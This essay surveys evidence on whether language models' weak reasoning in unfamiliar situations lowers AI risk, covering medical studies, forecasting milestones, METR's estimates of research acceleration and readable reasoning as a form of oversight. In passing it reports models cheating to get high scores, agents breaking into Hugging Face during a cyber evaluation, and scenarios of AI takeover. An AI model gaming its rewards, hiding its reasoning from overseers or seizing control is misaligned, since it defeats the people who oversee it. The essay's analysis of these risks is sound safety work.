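Models do much worse when an untrained person has to supply the facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. Some participants left out important symptoms, as real patients also do, and some didn't take up the model's correct suggestions. The participants weren't really ill, and the models dated from 2024.

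### Answering too soon

A good doctor who hears only part of a patient's history asks for the rest. Kahneman and Klein consider recognising that a situation is unfamiliar a mark of real expertise, and AI models have often been bad at this.

In *MediQ* (2024), Li, Balachandran and colleagues turned medical exam questions into conversations in which a simulated patient revealed facts only when asked. Telling the models of the time to ask questions lowered their accuracy. Accuracy improved when the software made the model estimate its confidence first and let it answer only if its confidence was high enough, but it was still lower than when the models had all the facts from the start.

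*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no proper answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer. One plausible explanation is that this training mostly uses answerable problems, so it rarely rewards models for saying they can't tell.

Developers told Metaculus that their forecasting bots sometimes made a related mistake, treating an open question as already settled and giving a nearly certain forecast. Among prize-winning bots in autumn 2025, those whose developers capped extreme probabilities tended to score higher. A cap limits how much a confident error lowers a bot's score, but it doesn't help the bot detect the error.

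These medical and abstention tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates may be out of date. In the Microsoft test, o3 gathered evidence well when the format required it to choose between asking, testing and answering. When a person types a symptom into a chatbot, nothing requires the model to make that choice, and the easiest response is to answer without gathering more evidence.

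### Training on degrees of belief

Developers could train models on problems where the right response is to be unsure. The difficulty is finding the right degree of doubt, since a real case has one outcome and doesn't come with a correct probability. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, get around this by generating the cases:

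1. A language model writes a short scenario with a few observations. For example, an athlete wins most of her matches but loses one.
2. A model turns the scenario into a program that states how the hidden facts, such as her strength and her effort on the day, produce the results.
3. Standard statistical software runs the program and calculates how probable each value of the hidden facts is, given the observations.
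4. Training pushes a smaller model towards that whole spread of probabilities, instead of towards a single answer.

They generated almost 15,000 scenarios about sport, health care and general subjects, and trained two small open models. On kinds of sports scenarios it hadn't seen in training, Llama 3 8B came much closer to human judgements, with R² rising from 0.51 to 0.78. (R² is 1 when one set of numbers perfectly predicts the other.) A version trained only on sport also improved on health care, which suggests it learned something more general than facts about athletes.

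The training changed the model's confidence far more than its knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 11. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on the average of each spread instead of the whole spread, the gap was still 22 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, did worse on the scenarios than even the untrained Llama. This may be weaker evidence of Gemini's ability than it seems, because the programs defined the correct answers. If a program assumes that athletes rarely have an off day, a model that reasonably assumes otherwise loses marks.

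The method also gives the model no practice in asking for the fact that would settle the matter, which doctors have to do too. Every scenario supplies a fixed set of observations and then requires an estimate, so the model learns how unsure to be about the evidence it has been given.

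## What the limit implies for estimates of danger

A system that can't work out anything nobody has told it would struggle to plan a coup or design its own successor. Some people have therefore treated the claimed limit as a reason to expect dangerous AI later rather than sooner. Their argument has three premises:

1. Present AI systems can't reason well in unfamiliar situations, which includes joining facts nobody has joined and drawing sound conclusions from incomplete evidence.
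2. An AI system would need this ability to do serious harm.
3. AI systems will go on lacking it for a long time.

Two-hop questions, maths problems and unfamiliar games test only whether present systems can join unconnected facts and reason from incomplete information. A model's failure on all of them would not be reassuring if it could do serious harm without that ability, or if its successor would pass them next year.

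### Who relies on the argument

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a June 2024 post on the LessWrong forum, argues that dangerous AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away if language models can't do general reasoning and neither larger models nor added software will fix that. The post defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations. As an example, its author wrote that an AI system could hardly carry out a coup if it couldn't schedule a meeting with the copies of itself involved in the plot.

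The author wasn't sure that the limit existed, and gave a 65% chance that the existing kind of model, with added tools, would improve enough to do original AI research. François Chollet thought at the time that language models would never do the work of AI researchers, however large they became. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it strikingly plausible that they would by 2027.

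Chollet and Aschenbrenner disagreed about what models can learn to do, but people on both sides of this dispute tend to assume that AI is dangerous only if models can reason in new areas as people do. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, which introduces the post's series, points out that fast scenarios such as AI 2027 need models to speed up AI research. Whether models can do that depends largely on this ability. Because both sides tend to share the assumption, it gets less scrutiny than it should.

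Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He is claiming that language models will continue to fall short of that level. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). His claim is about a present system, so he could be right about Astra even if a successor released next year were AGI. Neither claim includes a date.

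Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expect any such limit to disappear soon, and they attach dates to their forecasts. Dario Amodei in effect expects the same, since he has called for a slowdown and would have little reason to do so if he expected a lasting limit to cause one. He made the call on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) recounts. He also wrote in the essay that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry".

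### Putting numbers on it

Let L be the event that the limit lasts until some date, and D the event that AI does serious harm by then. The chance of harm is

P(D) = P(L) × P(D | L) + (1 − P(L)) × P(D | not L).

The figures in this table are invented, and only the arithmetic matters:

| Chance of harm if the limit lasts | Chance of harm if it doesn't | Estimate if P(L) = 0.6 | Estimate if P(L) = 0.2 |
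|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

In both rows, someone's confidence that the limit will last, P(L), falls by 0.4. This raises their estimate of danger by 16 percentage points in the top row but only 4 in the bottom row. The rise equals the drop in P(L) multiplied by the gap between the two conditional chances (0.4 in the top row and 0.1 in the bottom). That gap measures how much the danger depends on the ability to reason generally. Someone who thinks AI could do nearly as much harm without this ability should hardly change their estimate in response to good or bad news about AI reasoning.

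*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), published less than five months after the same author's earlier 2024 post, raised the 65% chance of original AI research to 80%. If we treat the remainder as the chance that the limit lasts, P(L) fell from 0.35 to 0.20. With the figures in the top row, that raises the estimate of danger by only six points, from 0.36 to 0.42, even though the author thought the new evidence should significantly change people's minds about reasoning.

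The calculation simplifies by keeping the conditional chances fixed. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research makes the limit less likely to last. It should also raise the conditional chance of 0.5, because faster research would leave less time to prepare once the limit has gone.

### Dates and definitions

Forecasters often seem to disagree when they are really forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project uses three milestones:

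- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The big change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.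 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, disagrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
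| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

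They then made new forecasts using several methods. Extrapolating from the recent improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to investigate, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from the speed-up reported by company staff gives the middle of 2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so the closeness of these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. The full model had also just made a badly wrong forecast, so its dates may be too early or too late.

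None of these milestones is itself a disaster. In November, Paul Christiano gave a series of lectures about what might follow them. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance that AI takes over at "something like a coin flip" if people build it as fast and as easily as they can. One of his reasons is that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* describes an interview in which Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, and the chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 70%.

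These are the views of a small and unusually worried group. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that even in that community, most people expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, and that others hotly dispute many of the community's premises. Mowshowitz thinks some of the new forecasts are an overreaction. He advises making plans that would work whether superintelligence comes in 2027 or later.

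### Cyber attacks and biology

Whether an AI system needs this ability to be dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Cyber attacks don't seem to require it. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk under the company's own safety framework. That July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

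An attacker doesn't always need an original idea. Many organisations are slow to repair well-known weaknesses, so a system that only applied known methods, quickly and to thousands of targets, could do a lot of damage. Denning, who doubts that machines will ever have human judgement, thinks AI can be dangerous without thinking as people do. Cyber attacks therefore belong nearer to the bottom row of the invented table, where the limit makes little difference.

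OpenAI made the assessment itself and could benefit commercially from making its model sound powerful. But the rating also led the company to restrict access to the model's full cyber abilities, which limits what it can sell, so marketing alone is an unlikely explanation for the rating.

The one randomised trial in biology is more reassuring. Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 novices doing laboratory work. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

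Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly nine percentage points worse with the models to six points better. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out that they nearly doubled a low success rate. It also didn't test the models of late 2026 or people who already have the training.

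The trial also doesn't show that poor reasoning by the models was the obstacle. A beginner can have a correct explanation and still lack the manual skill to carry it out, as with Denning's violinist. If a lack of practical skill holds novices back, a model that got better at joining facts wouldn't help them much, and the limit again makes little difference to the danger.

The premise is more plausible, and the limit does matter, when an AI system designs something new in biology or uses the hints left in its training data to infer what its developers filtered out.

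### How much of AI research needs the ability

Automated AI research matters most to the forecasts for 2027, and the premise seems strongest there. A researcher has to choose which of many possible experiments is worth running, which resembles picking a valuable pair of facts out of half a trillion. But AI can speed up research by taking over the routine parts.

The companies' own figures show large gains and uneven performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. OpenAI says people are still central to the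 work.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are weak evidence about productivity because the researchers didn't actually have to give anything up. Their actual use of agents is more convincing. In October, the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, though OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own agents.

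Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR (2026) worked out what that might mean for a researcher's whole output. One standard formula multiplies the amount of code C by the amount of other work W, each raised to a power that reflects its share of the researcher's time:

output = C^β × W^(1−β).

If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, β is 0.5. Writing eight times as much code while doing the same amount of other work then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. METR found that all the formulas it tried gave a factor above 2, but they all assume that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before AI. Even if it is, a researcher who gets 2.8 times as much done doesn't make the company progress 2.8 times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computing time.

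METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the pace of progress itself, using internal test scores, data on computing power and interviews with staff. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up is a factor of about 2, and it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes very roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. It also reports that Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

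This is the best independent evidence so far, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Critics in Mother Jones raised similar concerns about the missing data and about METR's position, because METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. The measured acceleration also comes partly from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one can still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

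In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that Anthropic's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

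Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the alarming charts measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that the success rate of AI systems on real research tasks drops below 80% once the tasks are longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

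Part of that gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. If the specialist were ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to a factor of about three or four. Naam also finds that the length of real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. This matters more than the gap, because steady exponential growth would soon close even a large gap.

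Naam's figures and METR's are compatible because Naam measures what AI does reliably without help, whereas METR measures how fast a company whose staff use AI makes progress. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. An assistant that fails at half of the longer tasks can still save a lot of time if its users can tell when it has failed. Naam and METR conflict more over what caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, while METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. The material Anthropic removed includes the evidence that might settle this.

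Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. If both findings are right, AI has helped double the pace of research while still lacking the most important part of the ability. So a worrying acceleration can begin before the limit is gone. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would need good research taste of its own, so the premise that danger requires the ability still seems sound in that case.

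Even full automation might not lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so produces better AI. The loop accelerates by itself only if the gains at each stage are large enough. Davidson now thinks better AI supplies much more labour than he had believed, so he expects automation sooner. But he has only slightly changed his view of how far labour can replace computing power. The pace has doubled without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later.

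### How long earlier limits lasted

The strong version of the premise is that models will never overcome this limit, and similar predictions have often been wrong. As recently as 2020, some researchers argued that no pure language model would ever be able to complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". According to the 2024 post, critics including Marcus had repeatedly said models could never do something shortly before the next version did it.

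Newer models soon weakened the post's own evidence too. It rested on three kinds of task that models did badly: restacking coloured blocks, planning trips and meetings, and solving ARC-AGI puzzles. The best earlier model had solved 57.6% of the block problems, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8%. In a harder version, testers disguised the problems with unrelated words so that models couldn't rely on familiar examples. Earlier models had solved at most 4.3% of these, and o1-preview solved 52.8%. The researchers who reported these results were known for doubting that language models can plan. ARC-AGI scores also rose steeply, and Cole Wyeth has largely withdrawn his challenge about novel insights.

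The planning tasks also failed as evidence, but for a different reason. Some of the apparent limit came from the test itself. A reader of the post found a question that asked for a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik. That adds up to 16 days, so the plan only works if a travel day counts towards two cities.

Some claimed limits on AI are worth taking seriously, because several have lasted. Nobody turned Cyc into an expert by typing in more common sense, even after 40 years. Dreyfus was wrong that computers could never drive, but his prediction held for decades. AutoGPT and similar programs prompted a model repeatedly to pursue a goal. In 2023, many people expected them to produce capable agents, but a year later the results were still disappointing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would take over radiology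 within about five years, and it didn't.

Models from GPT-3 through those of 2025 have had trouble joining separately learned facts without writing out the steps, and a trained model's weights still don't change as it works.

In each of these cases, the limit applied to one method, and changing the method overcame it. Critics had a point when they said that bigger text predictors alone wouldn't learn to reason, but that limit caused little delay, because developers began training models to reason at length in 2024. LeCun could be right that language models will never reach human-level intelligence and still be wrong to find this reassuring, if another design does reach it or if language models help researchers find one that does. One reader of the 2024 post argued that a missing ingredient makes the timing more uncertain but not necessarily later, since small systems that had the ingredient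 might quickly overtake large ones that didn't.

To matter for an estimate of danger, the limit only has to last until the date in question. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a limit has a one-in-five chance of being overcome each year. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is much too low to rely on but too high to leave out of the calculation. Forecasters who expect every limit to be overcome by next year are overconfident, as are critics who say a limit will never be overcome.

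### Reasoning that people can read

A limit can be reassuring because it keeps a system from doing something, or because it forces the system to write out its reasoning. The models that had to write down the name of Russ's spouse before they could say where she was born left a record of how they got the answer. If a model has to write out a complicated plan, people have a chance to read it before the model acts on it.

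This kind of oversight would lower the formula's value for the chance of harm without the limit. If readable reasoning let people catch enough problems to reduce that value from 0.5 to 0.4, the estimate in the top row would fall from 0.42 to 0.34. This drop of 0.08 is half the size of the increase that came from losing confidence in the limit.

The benefit depends on the text being an accurate and fairly complete record of the model's reasoning, and on somebody reading it, which gets harder as the amount of text grows. Ordinary engineering decisions could also remove the benefit. A company that adopted looped networks, or another design that does more of its reasoning internally, might get a more capable model for its money, but the people overseeing the model would be able to read less of its reasoning.

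Developers could teach each new model a fresh set of invented facts, test how well it combines them without writing out its reasoning, and publish the score. A sharp rise from one model to the next would be a warning that models can do important steps of their reasoning without writing them down.
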